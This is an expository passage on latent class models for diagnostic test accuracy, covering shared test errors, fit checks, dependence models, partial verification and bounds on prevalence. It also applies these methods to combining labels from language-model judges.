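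Some latent class models use additional information about each case, and their estimates of error rates can be too high or too low. Spencer had earlier used such a model to study 271 criminal trials in which the judge recorded the verdict they would have given, and both judge and jury rated the strength of the evidence. He estimated that juries convicted 25% of the defendants who should have been acquitted, and that judges would have convicted 37%. His extended theorem gives lower limits for the true rates. If its conditions hold, the estimate is too high by at most 0.3 percentage points for juries and 18 points for judges, whose true rate could therefore be as low as 19%. One condition is that the evidence ratings add no information about the correct verdict once the latent class is known. Spencer constructs a case that violates this condition, in which the estimated false-positive rate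 is near 100% when the true rate is about 50%.

These results concern only the gap between the latent class and the truth. Small samples and mistakes in specifying the model add further errors, which may make a test look better or worse than it is. In the trials, it is also unclear what counts as the truth. Spencer notes that if a defendant committed the crime but the prosecution failed to prove it, the correct verdict is "guilty" as a matter of fact and "not guilty" as a matter of law.

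### Two verdicts on the method

In their 2005 working paper, Pepe and Janes extended their warning about three tests to latent class analysis in general, because a model with more tests still needs an assumption that cannot be checked against the data. They wrote that "one cannot endorse the results of latent class analysis as being scientific". They cited *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, which found that a wrong assumption about how tests depend on each other can bias the estimates.

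The version published in 2007, *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance*, still holds that the estimates have no basis when independence fails. But it drops the general warning and instead asks researchers to justify their assumptions about dependence. The mathematics hadn't changed, and the milder advice seems easier to defend. The hearing study shows that the method can fail badly, but the same formulas give the right answer when tests err independently. The milder advice is still demanding, because anyone using the model on the hearing data would have had to explain why three hearing tests on the same person should make unrelated mistakes.

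Another reason for the milder view is that the alternatives may be worse. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, a simulation study, found that wrongly assuming independence is much better than treating an imperfect test as a gold standard. The hearing data are an exception. Whichever of the three tests we treat as the gold standard, the estimates for the other two are closer to their true accuracy than the latent class estimates are. With test 1 as the reference, for example, test 2 appears to have a sensitivity of 69% and a false-positive rate of 24%. The latent class estimates were 76% and 13%, and the true values are 63% and 36%. Using a reference test works better here because its errors and the shared errors bias the estimates in opposite directions and partly cancel. The latent class model corrects only for the reference's errors, so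 the bias from shared errors remains.

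## Can the data show that tests share errors?

Shared errors can badly bias a latent class model's estimates, and researchers can't detect them from the data when there are only three tests. With four or more tests, researchers can check for shared errors, but the usual checks often miss them and, when they do find a problem, tend to point to the wrong tests.

### What a fourth test adds

By the earlier count, J yes-or-no tests give 2^J − 1 free frequencies for the two-class model's 2J + 1 unknowns. The difference is the number of spare constraints, meaning relations among the frequencies that must hold if the model is right:

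(2^J − 1) − (2J + 1) = 2^J − 2J − 2

| Number of tests | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spare constraints | 0 | 6 | 20 | 50 |

Three tests leave none, which is why the wrong estimates in the previous section fitted their data perfectly.

Suppose the 10,000 invented patients take a fourth test, with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10%. Under the model, the covariance of any two tests is ρ(1 − ρ) times the product of their d values (sensitivity minus false-positive rate). If we split the four tests into two pairs and multiply the two covariances, each d appears in the product once, so it doesn't matter how we split them:

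c12 × c34 = c13 × c24 = c14 × c23 = 0.0052

If tests 1 and 2 share errors as in the previous section, c12 rises from 0.0768 to 0.12. The first product then becomes 0.0081 while the other two stay at 0.0052, a difference that independent errors can't produce.

These equalities account for two of the six constraints. Three more come from the three-test formulas, because all four possible sets of three tests must give the same prevalence. The last concerns the share of patients who are positive on all four tests.

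### The usual checks

In practice, researchers fit the model and compare its predictions with the data. The overall chi-squared statistic does this for every pattern of results at once:

χ² = sum over all patterns of (observed − expected)² / expected

If the model is right and the sample is large, the statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are spare constraints. Four tests have 16 possible patterns of results and leave six degrees of freedom. The statistic then exceeds 12.6 only 5% of the time, so a larger value counts as evidence against the model. A similar statistic, G², instead sums 2 × observed × log(observed / expected) over the patterns.

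Asselineau, Paye and colleagues (2018), in *Different latent class models were used and evaluated*, analysed five tests for the gut bacterium campylobacter in 623 French patients. All five tests were positive in 41 patients, but the independence model predicted 34.2. This pattern adds (41 − 34.2)² / 34.2, or about 1.35, to the chi-squared total.

Other checks compare two tests at a time. The pairwise chi-squared applies the same formula to the two-by-two table of one test against another, and a value above 3.84 suggests misfit. A residual correlation plot shows each pair's observed correlation minus the correlation the fitted model predicts, usually with a 95% interval. If the interval excludes zero, the model does not explain how far those two tests agree. *Bayesian Latent Class Models in Malaria Diagnosis* describes a similar plot that uses log odds ratios.

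Researchers often use the pairwise checks to repair the model. *Visual inspection with acetic acid as a cervical cancer test* combined four tests, and the two-class model fitted them badly. Visual inspection and colposcopy with biopsy had a large pairwise residual, so the researchers allowed those two tests to share errors, and the overall statistic fell from 150 to 85. The repair is plausible because both procedures involve looking at the cervix. But in general, this kind of repair is sound only if the tests with a large residual are the ones that really share errors.

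### Half a million simulated data sets

In *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024) tried the checks on simulated data, where they knew which tests shared errors. Each simulated patient took four tests. Tests 1 and 2 shared errors among ill patients, and no other pair did.

They varied the number of patients (500, 2,000 or 5,000), the prevalence (20% or 50%) and the correlation between tests 1 and 2 among the ill (0.5 or 0.9). They also set each sensitivity and specificity to 60% or 90%. This gave 504 settings, with 1,000 data sets for each. They fitted the model that assumes independent errors to every data set and dropped the 6% for which the fitting didn't converge.

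| Share of data sets in which the check found misfit | Residual correlations | G² | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere in the model | 74.3% | 64.5% | 67.5% |
| Between tests 1 and 2 (which share errors) | 12.1% | 10.3% | 10.3% |
| Between tests 3 and 4 (which do not) | 64.9% | 49.7% | 49.5% |

Every data set violated the independence assumption, so a perfect check would have found misfit in all of them. The overall chi-squared test missed it in about a third of the data sets, and in about half of those with only 500 patients. The residual plots were misleading about which tests shared errors, because they flagged tests 1 and 2, the pair that did, less often than any of the five pairs with independent errors.

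The plots flagged the wrong pair, tests 3 and 4, more often when there was more data, in 47% of the data sets with 500 patients and 80% of those with 5,000. They flagged the right pair, tests 1 and 2, in 7% and 17%. Stronger dependence also made the plots less accurate. When the correlation was 0.9 instead of 0.5, they flagged the right pair less often (9% against 15%) and the wrong pair more often (74% against 55%).

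The model overestimated the sensitivities of tests 1 and 2 by a median of 9.4 percentage points, and in the worst cases by about 40. It tended to underestimate the prevalence and the specificities of tests 3 and 4. Its 95% intervals contained the true sensitivity of tests 1 and 2 only about 18% of the time. With 5,000 patients, that fell to about 5%, because a larger sample narrows the interval around the wrong value.

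Subtil, de Oliveira and Gonçalves (2012) warned in *Conditional dependence diagnostic in the latent class model* that these tools tend to flag the wrong pair. Okkaoglu and colleagues later found the same problem in most of the much wider range of settings they tried. Their simulation is still simple compared with real tests, which may share errors in several pairs and among healthy people too.

### Why the checks point to the wrong pair

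In one of the settings, all four tests have a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, half of the patients are ill, and the correlation between tests 1 and 2 among the ill is 0.5. If all errors were independent, any two tests would agree on 82% of patients (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The shared errors raise the agreement between tests 1 and 2 to 86.5%, while the other five pairs stay at 82%.

As before, the model accounts for the extra agreement between tests 1 and 2 by overestimating their accuracy. That alone would predict more agreement with tests 3 and 4 than the data show, so the model also underestimates the accuracy of tests 3 and 4. The predicted agreement is then about right for five of the six pairs. It is too low for the sixth, tests 3 and 4, because the model underestimates the accuracy of both.

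The rule for the products of covariances shows how large this misfit is. The covariance is 0.1825 for tests 1 and 2 and 0.16 for every other pair. If the model matches every pair except tests 3 and 4, it has to predict:

c34 = c13 × c24 / c12 = 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.1825 = 0.14

When each test is positive for half of the patients, agreement is 0.5 + 2c, so the model predicts that tests 3 and 4 agree on 78% of patients instead of 82%. The model fitted by Okkaoglu and colleagues gave nearly the same agreement for tests 3 and 4, 79%, and gave 86% for tests 1 and 2. With 2,000 patients, these rounded figures give a pairwise chi-squared of about 11 for tests 3 and 4 and less than 2 for tests 1 and 2.

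In a few settings, the checks always identified the pair of tests that shared errors. In one, tests 1 and 2 have a sensitivity and specificity of 60%, and tests 3 and 4 still have 90%. Shared errors raise the agreement between tests 1 and 2 from 52% to 64%. The model could explain that increase only by predicting that tests 3 and 4 agree on about 55% of patients, when they actually agree on 82%. It fits the data better if it leaves the increase unexplained, so the large residual correctly appears for tests 1 and 2. But the accuracy estimates in this setting were unbiased anyway, so researchers had little need for the check.

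### One table, two explanations

An unusually high value of c12 × c34 may mean that tests 1 and 2 share errors, or that tests 3 and 4 do. Sometimes no amount of data can settle which. Here are 10,000 invented patients, half of them ill, grouped by how many tests in each pair were positive:

| | Tests 3 and 4 both positive | One positive | Neither positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests 1 and 2 both positive | 2,881 | 738 | 481 |
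| One positive | 738 | 324 | 738 |
| Neither positive | 481 | 738 | 2,881 |

These numbers result when tests 1 and 2 each have a sensitivity and specificity of 80% and share errors, with a covariance of 0.07 among both ill and healthy patients, while tests 3 and 4 each have a sensitivity and specificity of 90% and err independently. But the table and the full list of 16 patterns would be exactly the same if tests 1 and 2 were the accurate, independent ones and tests 3 and 4 were the less accurate ones that shared errors.

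Of the 481 patients who are positive on tests 1 and 2 but negative on tests 3 and 4, 7% are ill under the first explanation and 93% under the second. The overall check would detect shared errors in this table, because independent errors can't explain it, but it couldn't show which tests to distrust.

Okkaoglu and colleagues suggest that researchers who lack biological knowledge of the tests could add dependence terms one at a time and choose among the models with an information criterion. This is a score that rewards good fit and penalises extra unknowns. But the two explanations would get identical scores on this table.

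An exact tie like this requires special numbers, such as a prevalence of 50%, but near ties are a more general problem. In *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models* (2004), Paul Albert and Lori Dodd compared models that make different assumptions about how tests depend on one another. They showed that when there are only a few tests, likelihoods and other diagnostics may not identify the right model, yet choosing the wrong one can bias the estimates. Their evidence included simulations, data analysis and mathematical results for very large samples, so the problem is not limited to small studies.

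In the cervical cancer data, the two-class model still fitted poorly with one pair of tests allowed to share errors (p = 0.016). Allowing a second pair raised the p-value to 0.12. A model with three hidden classes and only one pair sharing errors reached 0.3. On the Akaike information criterion, where lower is better, the two-class model with two pairs scored 12,181 and the three-class model scored 12,178, which gives little reason to prefer either. But a researcher who chooses three classes also has to decide which of them count as ill, and the tests' sensitivity and specificity depend on that decision.

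### Small samples and missing checks

Real studies often have too few patients for even the overall check to work well. Van Smeden, Oberski and colleagues (2016), in *Problems in detecting misfit of latent class models in diagnostic research*, ran simulations based on three published examples. At sample sizes typical of diagnostic studies, the goodness-of-fit tests lacked the power to detect violations of independence large enough to matter. Passing a goodness-of-fit test is therefore only weak evidence that a study's diagnostic tests err independently.

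Adding tests creates more spare constraints but spreads the patients over more patterns of results. The five campylobacter tests have 32 possible patterns, but only 17 occurred, and only 10 included at least three patients. All the tests were negative in 84% of the patients. The chi-squared distribution is unreliable for such sparse data. If a model expects 0.1 patients with some pattern and one patient has it, that patient alone adds 8.1 to the statistic, and the threshold with 20 degrees of freedom is only 31.4.

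Van Smeden and colleagues found that a parametric bootstrap helps with sparse data. Researchers simulate many data sets from the fitted model, calculate the statistic for each, and check whether the value from the real data is unusually large by comparison. Asselineau and colleagues did this with 500 simulated data sets.

*A Monte Carlo evaluation of three methods* (2013) similarly found that comparing pairwise residuals with a chi-squared distribution did not work as intended. Bootstrapping the residuals did, and so did a score test, which estimates how much the fit would improve if two tests were allowed to share errors. The latter two methods give a better idea of whether a residual is too large to be chance, but they can't separate explanations that fit equally well.

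*Latent Class Models in Diagnostic Studies When There is No Reference Standard* (van Smeden et al., 2014) reviewed 64 studies and found that most assumed that test errors were independent within each of two classes. More than a quarter reported nothing that would let a reader check the model's assumptions or performance. The reviewers concluded that it is often difficult to judge whether such studies' results are valid.

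### When independent errors are believable

Defenders of the model argue that independence is sometimes a reasonable assumption. Walter, Riddell and colleagues (2013), in *Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods*, studied a variation in a gene that helps suppress tumours, for which each woman has one of three genotypes. A laboratory tested samples from 963 women by four methods, without knowing the other results, and any two methods agreed on at least 90% of the women.

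The researchers then added correlations between the methods' errors to the model, but this typically did not improve the fit significantly. One pair of methods seemed to share errors, but the result was no longer significant after they corrected for testing six pairs. They had no prior reason to suspect that pair, and one of their earlier studies had found no correlated errors even when three laboratories used the same method. They concluded that the independence model was valid here.

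Genotypes are a favourable case because none are mild or borderline, which removes a common source of shared errors. But the evidence is weaker than it looks. The two methods that seemed to share errors also agreed more often than any other two (on 95% of women), and the model estimated high accuracy for both. They may be accurate, or their shared errors may have inflated the estimates. All four methods also used DNA that the laboratory had copied from each woman's sample. If someone had mislabelled a sample, all four could have agreed on the wrong woman's genotype, and the model would have counted the result as correct.

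In the campylobacter study, the checks did reject independence. Three of the five tests detect proteins from the bacterium, so Asselineau and colleagues had a biological reason to expect those three to share errors. A model that allowed this improved the Akaike criterion by 29.6 points, compared with 17.6 for a model in which all five tests shared errors. Only the first model passed the overall checks, though narrowly, and two pairs of tests still showed misfit.

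That approach works only if the shared errors are detectable in the data. In 2021, *Statistics in Medicine* published an exchange on how robust the two-class model is, which included Albert's *Continued controversy in using latent class models for estimating diagnostic accuracy*. The dispute was about patients who fall into more than two hidden groups, and it used rapid tests for the bacterial infection leptospirosis in Tanzania as the example. An extra group can substantially bias the estimates even when goodness-of-fit checks would not routinely detect it.

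In an extreme case, the data could never show that tests share errors. Suppose that of 10,000 patients, 1,000 are ill, 1,000 have recovered but still carry antibodies, and 8,000 were never infected. Every test detects antibodies and responds to recovered patients exactly as it does to ill ones. Test 1 is positive for 90% of the ill, 90% of the recovered, and 10% of the never infected.

| | Two-class model | Truth |
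|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 20% | 10% |
| False-positive rate, test 1 | 10% | 19% |
| Positive predictive value, test 1 | 69% | 35% |

If the tests err independently within each group, the two-class model fits perfectly no matter how many tests there are. Adding tests would help only if some of them responded differently to recovered patients, as a test for the bacterium itself might.

*Improving interpretation of latent class models for diagnostic tests* (Dendukuri, 2026) proposes using causal diagrams to show what each test measures, and applies them in re-analysing published data on leptospirosis and childhood tuberculosis. In the invented example, a diagram would show that every test responds to antibodies, which both current and past infections can produce. Researchers could then see the problem before fitting a model, even though no check of fit would reveal it afterwards.

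## What can replace the assumption of independent errors?

Researchers who doubt that their tests err independently have four main options. They can build shared errors into the model, find out the true status of a few patients, measure whatever makes the tests err together, or report a range instead of a single estimate. All four require information beyond the test results.

### Building shared errors into the model

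The simplest dependence model adds a covariance for each pair of tests that may share errors. For tests 1 and 2 among ill people:

P(both positive | ill) = Se1 × Se2 + cov

Two tests can't both be positive more often than the less sensitive one is, so the covariance has an upper limit:

cov ≤ min(Se1, Se2) − Se1 × Se2

For tests with sensitivities of 90% and 80%, the covariance among people with the disease can be at most 80% − (90% × 80%), or 8 percentage points. The covariance for healthy people is calculated separately, using false-positive rates instead of sensitivities. When tests 1 and 2 shared errors in the invented example of 10,000 patients, the covariance was 4.32 points in both groups, just over half the limit.

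With only three tests, the independence model already uses all seven free frequencies, so researchers who add a covariance have to get its value from another source. The table shows what they would conclude from the 10,000 patients under different assumptions, with the covariance the same for ill and healthy people.

| Assumed covariance | Prevalence | Sensitivity, test 1 | Sensitivity, test 2 | Sensitivity, test 3 |
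|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independence) | 24% | 97% | 85% | 56% |
| 2.16 points | 22% | 93% | 83% | 61% |
| 4.32 points (the truth) | 20% | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| 6 points | 18% | 87% | 78% | 81% |

Every row fits the data perfectly, so testing more patients would not show which one is right.

Bayesian methods let researchers avoid assuming a single covariance. They state in a prior distribution how plausible they find each covariance, and the final interval for each test's accuracy reflects their uncertainty. Dendukuri and Joseph described how to fit dependence models this way in 2001, according to *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*. But where the data can't distinguish between covariances, the answer depends on the prior, which may contain assumptions the researchers don't realise they are making. In *Latent class multivariate probit and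 latent trait models for evaluating test accuracy*, Cerullo, Pinkney and colleagues (2025) worked out what one routine-looking prior implied about the correlation between two tests. The implied correlation had a median of 0.23 and a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.82, and the researchers who used the prior had given no reason for expecting such values.

Adding tests provides more frequencies, but it also creates more pairs of tests that may share errors. If every pair may share errors among both ill and healthy people, four tests have 21 unknowns and only 15 free frequencies, while five tests have 31 of each. Researchers therefore either choose which pairs may share errors or describe all the dependence with fewer unknowns.

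The latent trait model takes the second approach. It gives each person a hidden trait z in addition to their true status, such as the amount of antibody in their blood. For test j and true status d:

P(test j positive | d, z) = Φ(a + b × z)

The function Φ turns any number into a probability. Each test has its own a and b for each status. The value of a sets how often the test is positive in a typical person, and b sets how strongly the result depends on the trait. If b is zero for every test, the errors are independent.

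A single trait can't describe every pattern. Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, give the example of four tests for visceral leishmaniasis, a parasitic disease. Two of the tests depend on how much antibody the patient has and the other two on how many parasites are circulating, so describing the pattern takes two traits. Alternatively, a multivariate probit model gives every pair of tests its own correlation, and a log-linear model adds an interaction term for each pair that the researchers select. The log-linear model is also much faster to fit, taking 1.3 seconds on one simulated data set, compared with 51 minutes for a latent trait model.

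### Choosing the wrong dependence model

The 2023 simulation study that discusses Dendukuri and Joseph's work shows how much results can depend on the assumed structure of shared errors. Its simulated patients took four antibody tests, which could share errors, and a culture, which erred independently. In one scenario, where the antibody tests shared errors among ill people, a model that assumed independence gave 95% intervals that contained culture's true specificity only 8% of the time. A model that allowed shared errors only among healthy people did no better. With the correct structure, the intervals contained the true value 97% of the time.

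Allowing for dependence among ill people did little harm when all the tests were really independent, reducing efficiency by at most 2%. The study therefore recommends including dependence even when researchers are unsure whether it exists. However, the most general model, which allowed for dependence among both ill and healthy people, estimated culture's accuracy less precisely, and 3% to 13% of its fits had convergence problems.

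The study also re-analysed data from the 320 patients with suspected melioidosis, in whom the antibody test (ELISA) had appeared to have low specificity when researchers compared it with culture. The table gives estimates and 95% intervals under four assumptions about the antibody tests.

| Antibody tests share errors among | Sensitivity of culture | Specificity of ELISA |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 61% (53–69%) | 97% (93–100%) |
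| Ill people | 60% (52–69%) | 97% (92–100%) |
| Healthy people | 74% (59–97%) | 88% (72–99%) |
| Both | 67% (57–79%) | 95% (82–100%) |

The last model predicted the data best. The four models give different estimates, but under all four, culture misses many patients and the ELISA's specificity is higher than the 73% measured against culture. Agreement among several plausible dependence models is better evidence than a good fit by one of them, although all four could still be wrong in the same way.

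A more elaborate model isn't always better. Cerullo and colleagues compared the latent trait and multivariate probit models on simulated data. The latent trait model did acceptably on data generated from that model, but it failed when the correlations varied a lot between pairs of tests, sometimes doing worse than a model that assumed independence. The multivariate probit model did best overall. Errors in the estimated correlations mattered less when the tests were very sensitive, perhaps because the upper limit on the covariance is then low. For example, tests with sensitivities of 99% and 98% can have a covariance of at most 1 percentage point among ill people.

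These models are also easy to implement incorrectly. Cerullo and colleagues found that the code for an earlier simulation study by Koukounari and colleagues drew a new value of the trait for each test. The trait creates dependence only if all of a person's tests share the same value, so the study's conclusions about the latent trait model are unreliable.

Even a model with the correct structure for shared errors may give biased estimates if the sample is too small. Okkaoglu and colleagues simulated data based on tests for childhood tuberculosis, in which three tests for the bacterium and a skin test shared errors among ill children. With 2,000 children, fitting the model that had generated the data overestimated culture's sensitivity by an average of 7 percentage points. The bias was substantially smaller with 5,000 children. The researchers suspect that smaller samples contain too little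 information to separate shared errors from chance.

They also tried including an interaction for every pair of tests, with priors that pull weak interactions towards zero, so that researchers wouldn't need to know the structure in advance. When only ill people had shared errors, this worked about as well as specifying the correct structure. In a harder setting, where four of five tests shared errors among both ill and healthy people, only 78% of the fits converged. With 2,000 patients, the method identified about one in seven of the pairs that shared errors. Its estimates were still less biased than those from the independence model.

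Dependence models are most useful when researchers have thousands of patients and know from biology which tests share errors. That knowledge is unlikely to come from the data. Koukounari and colleagues, citing earlier work, report that two common forms of dependence are typically very hard to tell apart with ten or fewer tests.

Language-model judges can supply large samples cheaply. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) combined six judges' verdicts on whether a passage answered a question. It used a model of the same form as the log-linear one, which physicists call an Ising model. The researchers fitted the model to 2,500 items without using the correct answers. The combined verdicts were right 90% of the time, compared with 82% for a weighted vote that assumed independent errors. This shows that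 allowing for dependence can produce better verdicts, but not that the model estimated each judge's error rates correctly.

### Verifying a few cases

Albert and Dodd showed in 2004 that it is hard to choose between dependence models from test results alone. Their 2008 follow-up, *On Estimating Diagnostic Accuracy From Studies With Multiple Raters*, covers studies in which some patients also receive a gold standard test. Its "semi-latent" models use those patients' true status and treat everyone else's as unobserved. According to NIH's *Evaluating Diagnostics in the Absence of a Gold Standard*, verifying even a small percentage of patients makes the estimated error rates insensitive to the assumed dependence structure.

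The previous section's table shows why verifying a few cases can be so informative. It had two possible explanations: either tests 1 and 2 shared errors, or tests 3 and 4 did. These explanations imply very different disease rates among the 481 patients who were positive only on tests 1 and 2, and equally different rates, in the opposite direction, among the 481 who were positive only on tests 3 and 4. Researchers who verified a random 1% of the 10,000 patients would expect about ten from these two groups. The pair of tests that didn't share errors would be right about nearly all of the ten.

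The researchers have to control whom they verify. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (Egami and Shin, 2026) sets out the usual requirement. A patient's chance of verification may depend on test results or anything else that the researchers have recorded, but they must know that chance, and it can't be zero for anyone. They could verify one in five patients with conflicting results, counting each verified patient as five people, and one in fifty with unanimous results, counting each as fifty.

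Verifying only the patients whose tests disagree repeats the mistake of discrepant analysis. When tests 1 and 2 shared errors in the three-test example, 51 healthy patients were positive on all three tests and 38 ill patients were negative on all three, so researchers who checked only disagreements would never find them. Even with proper sampling, rare shared misses are hard to find. The 38 ill patients are among 5,533 with three negative results, and researchers would have to verify about 420 of the 5,533 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 38.

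Verified cases can also correct an estimate without any model of how the tests depend on one another. Egami and Shin describe a family of such methods, including design-based supervised learning and prediction-powered inference. If the researchers verify patients at random, the estimate of prevalence is:

Corrected prevalence = average predicted probability for everyone + average of (true status − predicted probability) for the verified patients

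In the three-test example, the independence model's predicted probabilities average 24%. If the researchers verify 500 patients at random, their true statuses will average about 4 points below their predictions, which lowers the estimate to about 20%. The standard error for the prevalence among these 10,000 patients is 1.2 percentage points, compared with 1.7 from the 500 verified patients alone. Shared errors make the predictions worse and the estimate less precise, but they don't bias the estimate.

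These methods require a gold standard that researchers can use at least occasionally. One exists for tumours but not for latent tuberculosis, and perhaps not for lies by AI models. If the test used for verification shares errors with the other tests, those errors can still bias the estimates of accuracy.

### Measuring the cause of shared errors

Sometimes researchers can observe what makes tests err together. In the earlier example of five raters, the errors were correlated only because some items were harder than others. If the researchers know which items are hard, they can analyse the easy and hard items separately, and within each group the errors are independent.

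Egami and Shin extend this idea to many features at once. They consider social scientists who use language models to label texts and then study how the labels relate to other variables. They assume that the models' errors are independent among texts with the same true label and the same observed features. These features can include length, language, writing style and an embedding (a list of numbers that represents a text's content). The assumption allows the models to make more errors on long texts, for example, if length is one of the observed features.

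Under this assumption, three labels per text are enough to estimate how each model's sensitivity Se and false-positive rate F vary with the features. The method then converts each label, scored 1 or 0, into a corrected score:

M = (label − F) / (Se − F)

For a model with 90% sensitivity and a 10% false-positive rate, a positive label becomes 1.125 and a negative one −0.125. Neither could be a true label, but the scores average exactly 1 over texts that have the property and exactly 0 over texts that don't. The three models' scores are then combined:

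H = M1 × M2 + M1 × M3 + M2 × M3 − 2 × M1 × M2 × M3

This combination protects against small mistakes in the estimated error rates. Suppose M1 averages 1.05 instead of 1 over the texts that have the property, while M2 and M3 are correct. H then averages 1.05 + 1.05 + 1 − 2.10, which is still 1. Researchers can use H in place of the true label in a regression.

When Egami and Shin simulated data that satisfied their assumption, 95% intervals from this method contained the true value 94.8% of the time. Intervals computed by treating the majority vote of the same three labels as correct contained it 1.8% of the time.

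In a harder test, Egami and Shin used 1,412 real online complaints from China, for which the assumption might not hold. They examined whether officials were less likely to report a complaint upward if it accused prefecture-level officials of wrongdoing. Experts and three language models (GPT-4.1, GPT-4 and Llama 4) labelled all the complaints, and the expert labels provided a benchmark. The table gives the estimated effect of an accusation on the log-odds of a report, and how often the 95% intervals contained the benchmark across 500 resamples of the data.

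| Labels used | Estimated effect | Intervals containing the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, all complaints (the benchmark) | −1.039 | – |
| One language model at a time | −1.869 to −0.388 | 15–57% |
| Three language models, Egami and Shin's method | −0.844 | 86% |
| Language models corrected with 500 expert labels | −1.279 | 98% |

According to the benchmark, an accusation cut the odds of a report by about 65%. Egami and Shin's method gives 57%, while the single models give estimates from 32% to 85%. The method is clearly better than trusting one model, but its intervals contained the benchmark less often than the nominal 95%, possibly because the models shared errors that the features didn't capture. Two of the three were GPT models, and Egami and Shin warn that models from the same family are more likely to make the same mistakes.

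With four or more labels per text, researchers can partly check the assumption. The spare constraints from the previous section now apply to each combination of features. Egami and Shin also check the final answer, since any three of the labels should give the same result, apart from chance. The invented patients with four tests, where tests 1 and 2 shared errors, would fail this check. The two sets of three that contain both test 1 and test 2 give a prevalence of 24%, and the other two sets give 20%. This disagreement reveals a problem but doesn't show which answer is right. If every test shares the same error, all the sets can agree on a wrong answer.

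Researchers can also allow for some shared errors by grouping the labels. GPT-4 and GPT-5 might form one group, two Claude models another, and an open-source model the third. Labels in the same group may share errors in any way, as long as the groups are independent of one another given the true label and the features. Each group then counts as one test with several possible results. People who label the texts without seeing the models' answers can form a useful extra group, even if they are less accurate, because they may make different mistakes.

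Grouping doesn't help if models from different companies all misread the same sarcastic remark and nothing in the features identifies it as sarcastic. When researchers seriously doubt the assumption, Egami and Shin recommend collecting some verified labels. Researchers can use these labels to test directly whether errors are independent, and to correct the final estimate even if they aren't.

### Reporting a range

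If researchers allow tests to share errors in any way at all, the results alone reveal nothing about prevalence. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, give a very short proof. Let P(u) be the observed share of people with the pattern of results u, and suppose that ill and healthy people both produce each pattern with probability P(u). Then for any prevalence θ from 0 to 1:

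θ × P(u) + (1 − θ) × P(u) = P(u)

If the tests are useless and agree only because they share errors, every prevalence fits the data perfectly. Conditional independence ruled out this possibility by requiring true status to explain all the agreement. Assuming that tests are no worse than chance doesn't rule it out, because useless tests are exactly as good as chance.

Chen and colleagues instead assume a minimum accuracy, based on verified cases or other outside evidence. Let w be the share of people a test flags, a its minimum sensitivity and b its minimum specificity. The test flags at least a × θ of all the people, because it finds at least that many true cases. It flags at most θ + (1 − θ)(1 − b), which would mean finding every true case and making as many false positives as the assumption allows. Rearranging the two inequalities gives:

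(w + b − 1) / b ≤ θ ≤ w / a

(If the lower bound is negative, it becomes 0, and if the upper bound exceeds 1, it becomes 1.)

Suppose a test flags 30% of people, and its sensitivity is at least 80% and its specificity at least 90%. The prevalence is then between 22% and 37.5%. It is 22% if the test finds every case but also flags 10% of non-cases, and 37.5% if the test gives no false positives but misses 20% of cases. Chen and colleagues prove that no narrower range is possible for a single yes-or-no test without further assumptions.

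A test of the method used 1,000 responses, 65% of which experts had classified as toxic. Three language models had also judged the responses, and the best of them, GPT-4, flagged 56.2% as toxic. If GPT-4's sensitivity and specificity are at least their measured values of 79.5% and 87.1%, the prevalence must be between 49.7% and 70.7%. Allowing for sampling error in the measured sensitivity and specificity widens the range to 46.8–74.4%. The other two models, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2, gave ranges that contained GPT-4's, so adding them didn't narrow it. The first range would have widened to 34.8–73.1% if it were known only how many models flagged each response, and not which ones.

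Asking one model the same question several times can narrow the range of possible prevalences if researchers use the full distribution of answers. Chen and colleagues simulated five questions per item with a true prevalence of 65%, and assumed that at least 70% of answers were correct, on average, for both positive and negative items. The overall share of yes answers limited the prevalence to between 38% and 81%, while the full distribution limited it to between 48% and 78%. For example, the full distribution rules out a prevalence of 80% because the positive items would have to average at least 70% yes answers, and even the 80% of items with the most yes answers average only 69%.

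The bounds hold no matter how the tests' errors are related, but only if the tests meet the minimum accuracies on the people or texts under study. A confidence limit accounts for chance variation in the sample used to measure accuracy, but not for a change in the kind of cases, such as milder disease or subtler insults.

The method also works poorly for rare conditions. If a test flags 5% of people and its specificity is only known to be at least 90%, all of the positives could be false. If the test's sensitivity is at least 80%, the prevalence could be anything from 0% to 6.25%. To show that there are any true cases, researchers would need evidence that the test's false-positive rate is below 5%.

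## How do psychologists check that a test measures what it is meant to measure?

Even when the assumptions of a latent class model hold, the model can't show that the class labelled "ill" contains the people who are ill. Suppose the three tests that the 10,000 invented patients took were all depression questionnaires. The model would still put 20% of the patients in one class and give test 1 a sensitivity of 90%. But the table of results could be the same whether that class contained the people with depression or the people who had been sleeping badly.

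Researchers could verify a few cases of a tumour, but for depression they would first have to define what they were verifying. Pepe and Janes list a related criticism of latent class analysis, that the accuracy of a test isn't well defined if the disease has no clinical definition.

A depression questionnaire's measured accuracy depends on how depression is defined, and testing more people wouldn't show which definition to use. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 people have at least five symptoms of depression, 60 have exactly four, and 840 have fewer. The questionnaire is positive for 90 of the 100, 30 of the 60 and 40 of the 840. If depression means having at least five symptoms, the questionnaire's sensitivity is 90% and its false-positive rate is 7.8% (70 of 900). If four symptoms are enough, the sensitivity is 75% and the false-positive rate is 4.8%.

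Real data on depression also leave open the choice between continuous scales and distinct groups. Prisciandaro and Roberts (2009) analysed the depression questions from a standard diagnostic interview in two ways. Factor analysis, which places people on continuous scales, suggested one scale for thoughts and feelings and another for bodily symptoms. Latent class analysis suggested three groups, which they named "severe depression", "moderate depression" and "cognitive–affective distress". To calculate a test's sensitivity, a researcher would have to choose a cut-off on the scales or decide which of the three groups counted as ill.

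### A network of predictions

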